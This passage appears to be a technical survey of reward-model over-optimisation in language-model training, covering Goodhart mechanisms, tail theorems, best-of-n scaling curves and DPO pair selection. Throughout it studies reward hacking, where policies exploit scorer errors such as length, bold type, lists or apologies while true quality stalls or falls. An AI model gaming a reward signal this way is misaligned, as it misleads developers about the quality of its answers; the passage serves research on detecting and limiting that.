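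The remaining mechanisms are causal and adversarial Goodhart. In causal Goodhart, the proxy tracks a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but selecting for length does not make answers informative. Gao and colleagues expect this to look much like the regressional case in their data. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. They thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this.

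### Heavy and light tails

The rare flaw is a simplified case of a more general question about how likely very large errors are. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. Power laws have heavy tails, while normal and exponential distributions have light tails.

Whether a very high score comes mainly from quality or from error depends on how likely large errors are. Suppose the score is quality plus error, quality is standard normal, and a response scores 10. If the error is also standard normal, a quality of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a quality of 0 with an error of 10, so the selected response is probably very good. If the density of large errors instead falls as 1/x⁴, an average response with an error of 10 is about 17,000 times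 as likely as a response of quality 5 with an error of 5.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is mainly about KL penalties, but its Theorems 5 and 6 cover what happens when only responses scoring above a threshold t are kept, as t grows. Best-of-n selection is close to this, since it keeps roughly the top 1/n of responses. Both theorems assume that quality and error are independent and that quality has a finite mean.

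Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed error. It requires the error X to be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. When the sum of two independent subexponential errors is very large, it is nearly always because one of them is very large. The theorem also requires quality V to have a sufficiently lighter tail than the error, so that t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero for some p > 1. Under these conditions, the mean quality of the selected responses returns in the limit to that of the reference policy.

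Theorem 6 covers very light-tailed error, where P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero, as it does for normal error. If quality also has no upper bound, the mean quality of the selected responses grows without limit. Exponential error does not meet the tail condition and falls in a gap between the theorems. With standard normal quality and exponential error of mean 1, for example, mean quality (the gold reward) levels off at 1 while the proxy reward keeps rising.

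Neither theorem implies that selection makes responses worse than the reference policy's. In the rare-flaw table, quality fell below its starting point only because flawed responses were worse than average. If they had been of average quality, heavy selection would simply not have improved quality. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) make the same distinction between a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless, and a strong one, under which it is harmful. They too find that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which applies.

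A language model with limited text length can produce only finitely many responses, so their scores are bounded and can't strictly have a heavy tail. But they can still look heavy-tailed over the range that selection can reach, which is what matters in practice. Kwa and colleagues used Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, to score 16,000 short texts generated by Llama-7B-chat, and the scores were approximately normal. Scores for strings of random tokens were harder to classify. A search for token sequences with extreme rewards reached only 2.24, while ordinary output averaged 0.33. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

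### When the error depends on the quality

If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of a response's true quality, over-optimisation should not happen. It does happen, and Kwa and colleagues think this is because the errors are not independent. The features that make a reward model overrate a response may also make the response bad. They mention two other explanations: a better search might find heavy tails, or the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open models they tested.

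The assumption is hard to weaken. A counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows that it is not enough for errors to be light-tailed and to average zero at every level of quality. In their example, quality is standard normal, and the scorer is exactly right about responses with quality below −1 or above 1. For those in between, it adds a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the middle group, because a large error is far more likely than an extraordinary response. The paper gives 0 as the limit of mean quality as the score threshold rises, but the limit works out to 1, because responses near the top of the middle group need the smallest error to pass the threshold. Either way, stricter selection eventually stops improving quality.

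In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) analyse two kinds of dependence between quality and error. In the first, the two are jointly normal and correlated, and quality varies more than error. As the score threshold rises, the mean quality of the selected responses still grows without limit, while the correlation between their scores and their quality goes to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination benign. Under any jointly normal distribution, a response's expected quality is a linear function of its score, so correlation between quality and error cannot by itself make expected quality rise and then fall.

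In their other example, quality follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and poor responses are the ones likely to receive large errors. The error then has a heavy tail overall. In the simplest version, responses that score above a large threshold m have a mean quality of about 1/m, so a threshold of 100 leaves a mean quality of 0.01. Selection drives quality towards zero, the worst possible value, which neither of Kwa and colleagues' theorems allows. Making the error's tail somewhat lighter speeds up the decline, because a given large error is then even stronger evidence of a poor response. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing which responses have the large errors as well as how heavy the error's tail is.

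### Right and wrong answers competing for the top score

For problems with a definite answer, researchers can measure that directly by comparing the scores of correct and incorrect responses. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) starts from the fact that best-of-n returns a correct answer only if the highest-scored correct response outscores the highest-scored incorrect one.

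Suppose that correct responses have normally distributed scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and incorrect ones have μ_w and σ_w. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). When n is small, the means largely determine which group contains the highest-scored response. As n grows, the σ term dominates, and the highest score comes from the group with the greater spread. If correct responses have the higher mean but incorrect responses have the greater spread, accuracy rises and then falls, eventually to zero. If correct responses have both the higher mean and the greater spread, accuracy keeps rising. If they have the lower mean but the greater spread, accuracy falls before it recovers.

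Setting the two maxima equal gives the turnover point:

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

For example, RAMO, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, gives correct answers to the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark a mean score of −2.8 with a variance of 0.49, and incorrect answers a mean of −4.0 with a variance of 1.4. The means differ by 1.2 and the standard deviations by 0.48, so the exponent is about 3.1 and n* is about 22. The same calculation for another reward model, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen version, gives an n* of about 125. When the two standard deviations are nearly equal, n* can exceed 10^30, so the predicted decline has no practical meaning.

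The formula is a rough guide because it gives the n at which the incorrect maximum catches up, not the n at which accuracy peaks, and because √(2 ln n) is a poor approximation for small n. At n = 22 the approximation gives 2.5, but the highest of 22 standard normal draws averages 1.9, and that average doesn't reach 2.5 until n is almost 100. Even so, the predicted n agreed well with the best n in simulations with normal scores. The worked values above also use averages over a whole benchmark, although the formula applies to individual problems.

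Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 2,878 pairings of a language model with a problem in mathematics, formal proof or programming, using 10,000 responses for each pairing. Correct answers had the higher mean score in 89% of cases. In 71% of all cases, correct answers had the higher mean and incorrect answers had the greater variance, which is the condition for an eventual decline.

Yet overall accuracy rose with the Skywork model, from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5%, and with four other reward models it kept rising up to n = 8,192, the largest value tested. On the problems that the researchers classed as reward hacking, accuracy with the Skywork model fell from 15.7% to 4.9%, but a fall was certain because they chose those problems for their falling accuracy.

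Part of the explanation must be that n* is often out of reach. The shape of the distributions probably matters too. On GSM8K, the incorrect answers' scores had a longer tail on the low side than on the high side for all six reward models. Some of their extra variance therefore came from wrong answers that scored too low to be selected, and to that extent the variance overstates the danger.

### From selected responses to habits

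The reward model's errors affect which response is chosen, but training does not pass all of them on to the policy. If the errors follow no pattern, the chosen responses for thousands of prompts have only their quality in common, so the policy should learn that. In the Gaussian case, the half of each margin that comes from error would then waste training effort without teaching the policy anything wrong. Errors with a common cause can change what the policy learns. If the reward model gives a bonus for length, long responses are chosen in prompt after prompt, and the policy can learn to write longer answers. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments their optimised policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been preferable.

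Even a small share of bad targets may be enough to teach the policy the rare flaw. Among 150,000 best-and-worst pairs with n = 5, the chosen response has the flaw in about 3,700. The rejected response almost never has it, since that would require all five samples to be flawed. The policy therefore gets thousands of examples of the flaw to imitate and almost none to avoid, and the DPO loss sets no target for how common the flaw should become.

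One round of fine-tuning on the best sample alone can raise the flaw's rate only to 2.5%, its rate in the best-of-five distribution that the policy learns to copy. If developers repeat the procedure, starting each time from the newly trained policy, the rate rises to 12%, 47% and 96% over the next three rounds, because four rounds of best-of-5 amount to one round of best-of-625. This assumes that each round copies its target perfectly and that the reward model stays the same. Developers who collect new human comparisons between rounds have a good chance of catching the flaw once it is no longer rare.

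### Why errors among the highest scores matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, ask which of a reward model's errors do the most damage to a trained policy. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- Under the reference policy, gold rewards are spread uniformly between 0 and 1.
- The proxy reward is a function f of the gold reward, and it has the same uniform distribution. The scorer may put responses in the wrong order, but it uses each part of the scale equally often.
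- The trained policy is the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective.

Under these assumptions, the KL divergence depends only on β and not on the scorer's errors. The policy's mean gold reward is

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · e^(u/β) du / ( β(e^(1/β) − 1) ),

where f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of a response with proxy reward u. This is a weighted average of true quality, with weights that grow exponentially with the score. At β = 0.1, the policy is 1.3 nats from the reference, slightly further than best-of-8. The top tenth of scores then has 63% of the weight, and the bottom tenth less than 0.01%.

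Putting several kinds of error into the formula at β = 0.1 gives the following results. The reference policy's mean gold reward is 0.50.

| Reward model | Mean gold reward after training |
|---|---|
| No errors | 0.90 |
| Bottom half of responses ranked in reverse | 0.90 |
| Top tenth ranked in reverse | 0.89 |
| Top half ranked in reverse | 0.60 |
| Worst 5% of responses scored above all others | 0.56 |

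Reversing the top half does about 150 times as much damage as reversing the bottom half. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation comes mainly from inaccuracy in the high-reward region, and that ranking the best responses correctly is enough to guide training well. Within that region, the table suggests that confusing excellent responses with very good ones does little harm at this β, whereas giving top scores to even a few poor responses can undo most of the benefit of training.

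The researchers also have experimental evidence from reward models that grade answers against a written checklist. They revised one set of checklists by comparing pairs of good answers and another by comparing pairs of very good answers. The second set agreed with the judge more often on high-quality pairs (45.8% against 42.2%, counting ties as errors) and slightly less often on low-quality ones (66.7% against 67.9%). Policies trained with the second set did better on general, medical and financial tests. The differences in accuracy are small but in the direction the theorem predicts.

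The assumptions leave out some important cases. Treating gold rewards as uniform means measuring quality by rank, so even a dangerous answer can count as no worse than last in the ranking. If the proxy is a function of the gold reward, equally good responses get equal scores, which rules out a length bonus that scores a long answer above an equally good concise one.

The third assumption fails when the loss uses the worst sample directly. In the theorem, wrongly giving a good response the lowest score does little damage, because the policy stops producing it and produces other good ones instead. With best-and-worst pairs, the loss uses that response as the example to avoid. DPO gives the log-probabilities of the two responses equal weight, so an error in the lowest score can affect the update as much as an error in the highest. Responses also share the network's parameters, so making one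 less likely can make similar ones less likely too. For instance, if a reward model underrates short answers, training may make correct short answers less likely even on prompts where the reward model never scored one.

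## At what point more selection lowers real quality

Heavier selection can keep improving answers, stop helping or make them worse, depending on the reward model's errors. Only experiments can show when a real reward model starts to make answers worse. Most experiments pick one answer from many and leave the policy unchanged, while fewer train a policy on the scores. The results can differ because a trained policy may score higher than the answers it learned from, or never score as high.

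### The curves of 2022

The standard measurements come from Gao and colleagues, who in 2022 optimised against proxy reward models of different sizes and checked the results with the larger gold model that had labelled the training data. In the main experiment, they trained each proxy on 90,000 comparisons. The policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They optimised it separately with best-of-n, using n up to 60,000, and with PPO. They scaled the gold reward so that one unit equals one standard deviation.

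Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. The gold reward then followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)

Here the fitted constant α determines the early gains, and the fitted constant β determines how quickly over-optimisation cancels them. This β is unrelated to the coefficient on drift in the penalised objective.

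The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero and the gold reward is α²/(4β). The curve is symmetric about its peak, so the gain is gone at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more slowly, losing all its gain at 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

The following values use invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25, with the usual formula for the divergence of best-of-n.

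| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4.0 | 0 |

The peak is broad because divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so any n from about 16 to 1,000 comes within roughly 10% of the best result. With a worse scorer (β = 0.5), the peak moves to n = 6 and is half as high, and the whole gain is gone by n = 147. The published DPO recipes use four to eight samples, which would be well short of the peak with the better scorer but at the peak with the worse one.

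Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the formula successfully predicted the results. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of training. Neither formula describes the proxy reward, which kept rising, and the researchers could not find a satisfactory fit for it.

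### What moves the peak

The size of the proxy reward model had the clearest effect. Larger proxies had a smaller β under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and optimising against them produced a higher peak gold reward. The coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of proxy size, smoothly enough for the researchers to predict the peak gold reward from the proxy's size.

More preference data also raised the gold reward, but the coefficients did not follow as clean a pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed close to chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold reward as one pass, whereas four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. There was weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that loss through size or through data.

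Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold rewards. This is surprising because a larger policy might be expected to find the scorer's errors faster. However, they tested only these two sizes, so they could have missed a trend.

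They also used the reinforcement learning curve to predict what happens if developers collect fresh human judgements and train a new reward model during training. Suppose they do this k times, and each round covers a distance of d/k. One round then earns (d/k) · (α − β · ln(d/k)), and k rounds together earn

R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d + β · ln k).

Refreshing the reward model therefore adds β · d · ln k. The formula puts the new peak k times as far out and k times as high, which can't continue indefinitely as k grows, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail once the rounds become too short. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up, but they tested neither assumption. Since the added term contains β but not α, refreshing should reduce the losses from optimising too far without improving the early gains.

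### How the peak grows with preference data

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues found that the achievable gain in gold reward grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the limit on the KL divergence.

The formula comes from a simplified model. There is a fixed stock of possible responses with independent, normally distributed gold rewards of standard deviation σ. Each response is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability p, and whoever chooses the pairs to compare does so without knowing the rewards. Under these assumptions no policy can gain more than

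σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

Two separate limits apply to how much a policy can gain. First, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are candidates for the prompt. The data contain no information about any others, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of these, and the best of m normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 ln m). Second, even with a perfect scorer, a policy within K nats of the reference can't gain more than σ√(2K). The bound holds with noisy labels and for any way of fitting the reward model. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can reach it up to a constant factor.

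More data therefore helps slowly, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by only 41%. The formula also suggests that K should grow with log(pM), because a smaller K leaves information unused and a larger one exceeds what the data can support. For best-of-n, K is about ln n − 1, so n can grow as a power of M.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Instruct to generate 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then labelled 300 pairs per prompt with their gold model. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons and applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward at any n. With the smallest proxies, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

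The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. For the same proxies, plain log M explained 99.0%, and it fit marginally better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. Each fit is based on ten trained proxies. For the larger proxies, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, √(log M) fit better than log M by a statistically significant margin.

In both studies, the gold reward grows roughly in proportion to √KL early in the curve. The studies differ on small datasets. Gao and colleagues found almost no learning below 2,000 comparisons, whereas the 2026 fit runs smoothly down to 600, perhaps because its proxies started from much stronger language models.

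Beyond the peak, Gao and colleagues' curves fall, but the 2026 bound only limits gains and includes no decline. In the proof that this limit is reachable, the proxy reward equals the expected gold reward given the data, so a policy that raises one raises the other by the same amount. An ordinary reward model has no such guarantee. The experimental fits use only the best n for each proxy, so they show how much a developer who stops at the right n can gain from more data, but not how much quality is lost by missing it.

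### Why reward error makes a large n harmful

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound that does include the cost of going too far. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on samples from the reference policy, and let R_max be the highest possible reward. Choose some good policy as a standard of comparison, and let C be the average, over that policy's responses, of its probability divided by the reference policy's. If the standard is to answer correctly, and 20% of the reference policy's samples are correct, C is 5. Leaving out constant factors, and provided that n is large enough compared with C, best-of-n falls short of the standard by at most

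R_max · C · ln(R_max/ε) / n + √(n · ε²).

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because best-of-n selection can multiply the probability of a response by up to n, and so can multiply the average squared error, ε², by up to n. The average error of the selected response can then be as large as √(n · ε²).

For example, suppose a reward model is exactly right except on 1 response in 200, which it overrates by 1 point. Then ε² is 0.005, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.07. At n = 200, however, the second term equals 1, the size of the mistake on that one response.

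The best n balances the two terms and grows as 1/ε^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor, so reducing the reward model's error to an eighth allows four times as many samples. Huang and colleagues also construct problems on which best-of-n loses about √(n · ε²), so no better general guarantee is possible. These are worst cases, in which the errors fall on rare responses that are likely to be sampled only when n is large. A reward model whose errors are spread evenly would do much better than the bound.

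Their experiments include both outcomes. Best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems rose and then fell as n increased for several policies when the reward model was OASST, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The proxy reward stayed high. The next table gives the change in accuracy for one policy, Phi-3-Mini, at n = 8,192. MATH contains harder mathematics problems, and the MMLU questions cover mathematics and chemistry.

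| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

With the weakest scorer, choosing the best of 8,192 answers was worse on GSM8K than taking one at random. Performance also fell on MMLU, but the margin of error was almost as large as the fall. The other three scorers still produced gains with 8,192 answers, although testing one sample size can't show whether those gains would have been larger with fewer answers. Size alone does not explain the scorers' ranking, since the 3-billion-parameter model beat the largest one on MATH by a wide margin. The paper also proposes a more cautious selection rule, which did better than best-of-n when both used the weakest scorer.

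Noisy labels can make quality decline much earlier. According to Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Dubois and colleagues (2023) found that best-of-n got worse beyond n = 16 when 25% of the preference labels were wrong. Human annotators disagree at about that rate. If a threshold of 16 is typical, recipes that draw four to eight samples are below it by a factor of only two to four.

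The earlier result about where the gold reward peaks may not be typical. In Aouad and colleagues' noisy experiments, which flipped 33.6% of the labels, the peak gold reward still grew steadily with the number of comparisons. This is compatible with the earlier result because it concerns the peak's height rather than its position. But Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on noiseless labels, so their curves may make large values of n look safer than they are with human data.

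### When the policy itself is trained

The best-of-n results above were obtained without changing the policy. The most direct evidence on training comes from running DPO on best-and-worst pairs with different values of n. Xiao and colleagues did this and found that results got worse as n grew. Most of the other evidence comes from different forms of training.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or loss. Best-of-n stays close to the reference policy, whereas each reinforcement learning step starts from the policy changed by the previous step. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows much less optimisation in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n, and the divergence at which best-of-n peaks can't serve as a stopping point for training. The methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy reward.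 Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first but reached a higher gold reward in the end. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at a given divergence.

In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiments, win rates as judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell under all three training methods: DPO, IPO and SLiC, which also learns directly from preference pairs. The researchers tried seven settings of the constraint on drift. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so the results don't show which of the two formulas is right.

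Model size mattered much more here. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and began to deteriorate almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO hardly deteriorated at all. In DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a small policy means a small reward model, and small reward models did badly in the 2022 experiments too. The result therefore need not conflict with the finding that policy size makes little difference.

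Training statistics were little help in predicting over-optimisation. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the model's accuracy at ranking preference pairs both had almost no relation to its win rate. Smaller models relied more on length as a guide to quality, but a length penalty did not prevent over-optimisation.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to how few of the possible responses the preference data cover. Suppose there are three possible responses, and one annotator prefers the first to the second while another prefers the second to the first. The DPO loss is lowest when those two keep the same relative probability as before training, however much probability goes to the third response, which nobody has judged. In a toy experiment with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. The main experiments show that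 this type of loss can over-optimise, but they used fixed pairs from an existing dataset rather than pairs picked by a scorer, so they did not test the effect of selection.

### Small biases that training amplifies

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained on best-and-worst pairs and traced a bias from the preference data to the finished policy. They took UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labelled by GPT-4, and removed every pair in which either response contained one of the formats they were studying, leaving 71,600 pairs. They then added a few pairs in which only the preferred response used a list or bold type.

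A small number of training pairs was enough to bias a reward model towards certain formatting. A model trained on the cleaned data preferred the version with a list 51% of the time. Adding about 500 list pairs, 0.7% of the data, raised this to 77.5%, and the same share of bold pairs raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Widely used reward models have similar biases even when no one has tampered with their data. ArmoRM preferred the bold version 98% of the time, although it helped Phi-3-Mini on all three benchmarks above, so a reward model can be reliable on one kind of task and easy to exploit on another.

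Selecting answers at inference had a modest effect on formatting. The researchers used a reward model trained with 0.7% of bold and 1.4% of list pairs to choose among n answers from Llama-3-8B-it. As n rose from 1 to 256, the share of chosen answers with bold type went from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

For training, they sampled five responses to each of 59,000 prompts, paired the best with the worst and ran DPO. The trained policies used more bold type and more lists than the original policy, regardless of which of the four reward models scored the responses. This happened even with the reward model trained on cleaned data, so removing a format from the preference data did not stop the reward model from scoring it higher.

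In another experiment, repeating the process made the bias stronger. The researchers divided the prompts into three sets and drew fresh samples from the newly trained policy before each round, keeping the same reward model throughout. After one round on about 20,000 pairs, the policy was already as biased as one trained on all 60,000 pairs at once, and later rounds increased the bias further. The total number of scored responses was the same in both cases, so the extra bias came from sampling the updated policy. Gao and colleagues analysed the opposite approach, in which new human judgements replace the reward model between rounds.

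Zhang and colleagues counted formats but did not measure quality. Their results therefore show that a policy learned a scorer's preference, but not that its answers got worse. The figure of under 1% applies to biasing a scorer, while the iterative experiment used the reward model with both biases, for which the added data came to 2.1%.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept producing apologies for the inflated scores until the reinforcement learning run collapsed. The paper gives no figures for this case, so it illustrates the failure but does not show how common it is or how much optimisation it took.

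The same paper tests a way to update the reward model during training without new human labels. At each step, the method feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model and adjusts a small part of the reward model, using the highest- and lowest-scored responses in a group as a new preference pair. With Llama-3-8B as the policy, this raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs from 72.3% to 78.6% and the policy's length-adjusted win rate on a chat benchmark from 28.4% to 34.5%. Because the new labels come from the reward model's own scores, they could repeat its confident mistakes, such as overrating apologies.

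## What the lowest-scored sample adds as a negative example

In the BoNBoN experiments, training on the best and worst samples together worked much better than fine-tuning on the best alone, so the worst sample can be useful, but it can also cause problems. If the reward model underrated a good response, training pushes the policy away from it. The response may also be so obviously bad that rejecting it teaches the policy little. Or the policy may reduce the loss by making both responses less likely, which doesn't determine what it will write instead. Only the first problem comes from a scoring error, so a perfect reward model would not prevent the other two.

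### How much the rejected response matters

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* works out which policy minimises the DPO loss for given distributions of chosen and rejected responses. If the two responses in a pair are independent of each other, that policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · ( π_chosen(y | x) / π_rejected(y | x) )^(1/β).

Training therefore favours responses that are common among the chosen and rare among the rejected. For the bread prompt, with β = 1 and the best of four samples as the chosen response, the formula gives the padded answer D a probability of 34% if the rejected response is a random sample. This is D's share of the chosen responses. If the rejected response is the worst of the four, D's probability rises to 98%, because D is almost never rejected. It has the lowest score only when all four samples are D, which happens once in 10,000 times. With β = 0.1, a common setting,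 D's probability would exceed 99% in both cases. Real training runs stop long before they reach this solution, but the formula shows that rejecting the worst sample instead of a random one pushes the policy harder towards the top of the scorer's ranking.

The paper uses the same formula to argue that the rejected response matters less than the chosen one. Two rejected distributions that differ only where chosen responses are rare lead to nearly the same policy. The argument doesn't fully apply to random and worst samples, because they also differ at the top of the ranking, where chosen responses are common. The paper's experiments still support its conclusion.

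The researchers collected five responses per prompt, ranked them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model, and varied which two they paired. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the pairs with DPO and tested it on AlpacaEval 2. In this 805-question benchmark, a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4-Turbo, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. On UltraFeedback prompts, pairing the best response with the worst gave a length-controlled win rate of 36.5%. Rejecting the second-best response instead of the worst lowered this only to 33.6%, whereas choosing the fourth-best instead of the best lowered it to 25.8%. When the chosen response stayed the same, widening the score gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. *AIR* (2025) also found that absolute quality matters, since pairs scored 9 and 7 trained better policies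 than pairs scored 3 and 1.

Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone reached 35.8%, close to the 37.6% from a version of DPO that drew its rejected responses from the current policy. This seems to contradict Gui and colleagues, who gained little from the best samples alone. The likely reason is that Gui and colleagues used the model's own samples, while the newer experiment took its chosen responses from existing datasets and other models, so the policy could learn things from them that it would not have written itself. When a policy trains only on its own samples, the rejected response probably matters more.

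*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) reports that researchers disagree about whether a rejected response should be as far below the chosen one in quality as possible or nearly identical to it. When the chosen responses are ordinary samples from the reference policy π_ref, the paper shows that the ideal rejected responses for reaching a target policy π* follow a distribution proportional to π_ref · (π_ref / π*)^β. For a small β, this distribution is close to the reference policy. If the target is best-of-8 and β is 0.01, the rejected responses would be at the 48th percentile on average, while the worst of eight samples averages the 11th.

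### Best-and-worst pairs as n grows

Xiao and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the worst sample can be too extreme. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and two base models from the same families, first fine-tuned on conversations. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they drew between 5 and 200 responses, scored them with ArmoRM, and ran DPO for one pass over pairs of the best- and worst-scored responses. Drawing more responses did not steadily improve any of the four models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct declined most clearly, and Mistral-7B-Instruct improved slightly before it declined.

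Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 23.75% before training. Training raised it to 45.23% at n = 5, 46.88% at n = 20, 42.98% at n = 60 and 42.01% at n = 400. A win rate measured on 805 questions has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so the rise from n = 5 to n = 20 may be chance. The later fall is less likely to be chance, and the win rate without length control also fell, from 47.86% at n = 5 to 42.04% at n = 400.

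To find out which end of the pair was responsible, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 samples per prompt and picked out seven: the lowest-scored, the highest-scored, and those closest to the mean score μ and to one and two standard deviations σ on either side of it. Seven responses form 21 kinds of pair, so with four models they trained 84 policies. The pair at μ + 2σ and μ − 2σ did best in most cases. It brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 48.18%, about three points above the usual best and worst of five. They repeated part of the experiment with 400 samples per prompt, with these length-controlled win rates:

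| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |

When the chosen response had the highest score, rejecting an average response worked about six points better than rejecting the worst one. Pairs with nearly equal scores did poorly, and pairing the highest-scored response with the one at μ + 2σ reached only 28.4%. Poorly chosen pairs lost much of the benefit of training, but no kind of pair left a policy worse than it started.

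The researchers also tried the responses with scores closest to three and four standard deviations below the mean and got about the same results as with the worst response. This is unsurprising because the lowest of 200 normally distributed scores averages 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, so the response closest to either point was usually the worst one.

Their remedy is to take the best of n responses as the chosen one and the worst of just five as the rejected one, so that only the chosen response becomes more extreme as n grows. Results improved in all four models as n rose from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop in Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. With a reward model from the Skywork series instead, the gains levelled off but did not reverse. Scores on tests of science, common sense, truthfulness and mathematics stayed above or close to those of the starting model.

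The lowest-scored of five samples is further from μ − 2σ than the paper suggests. If scores are normally distributed, its score averages 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. However, the table shows that using a response at μ − σ as the rejected one worked nearly as well as using one at μ − 2σ.

The improvement over common practice is small, about one or two percentage points for 80 times as many samples. With 400 samples, pairing the highest-scored response with one at μ − 2σ gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 49.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and 37.3% on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. Xiao and colleagues quote results from Meng and colleagues (2024), who had reached 48.2% and 35.2% with DPO on the best and worst of five samples.

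### Why the worst of several hundred did poorly

Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. Training loss fell furthest on best-and-worst pairs, but those pairs did not produce the best policies. They argue that the expected gap between the highest and lowest of n scores grows roughly as 2σ√(2 ln n). Once the gap is large, −log sigmoid(gap) is nearly flat, so the pair provides little useful signal and training fits statistical outliers.

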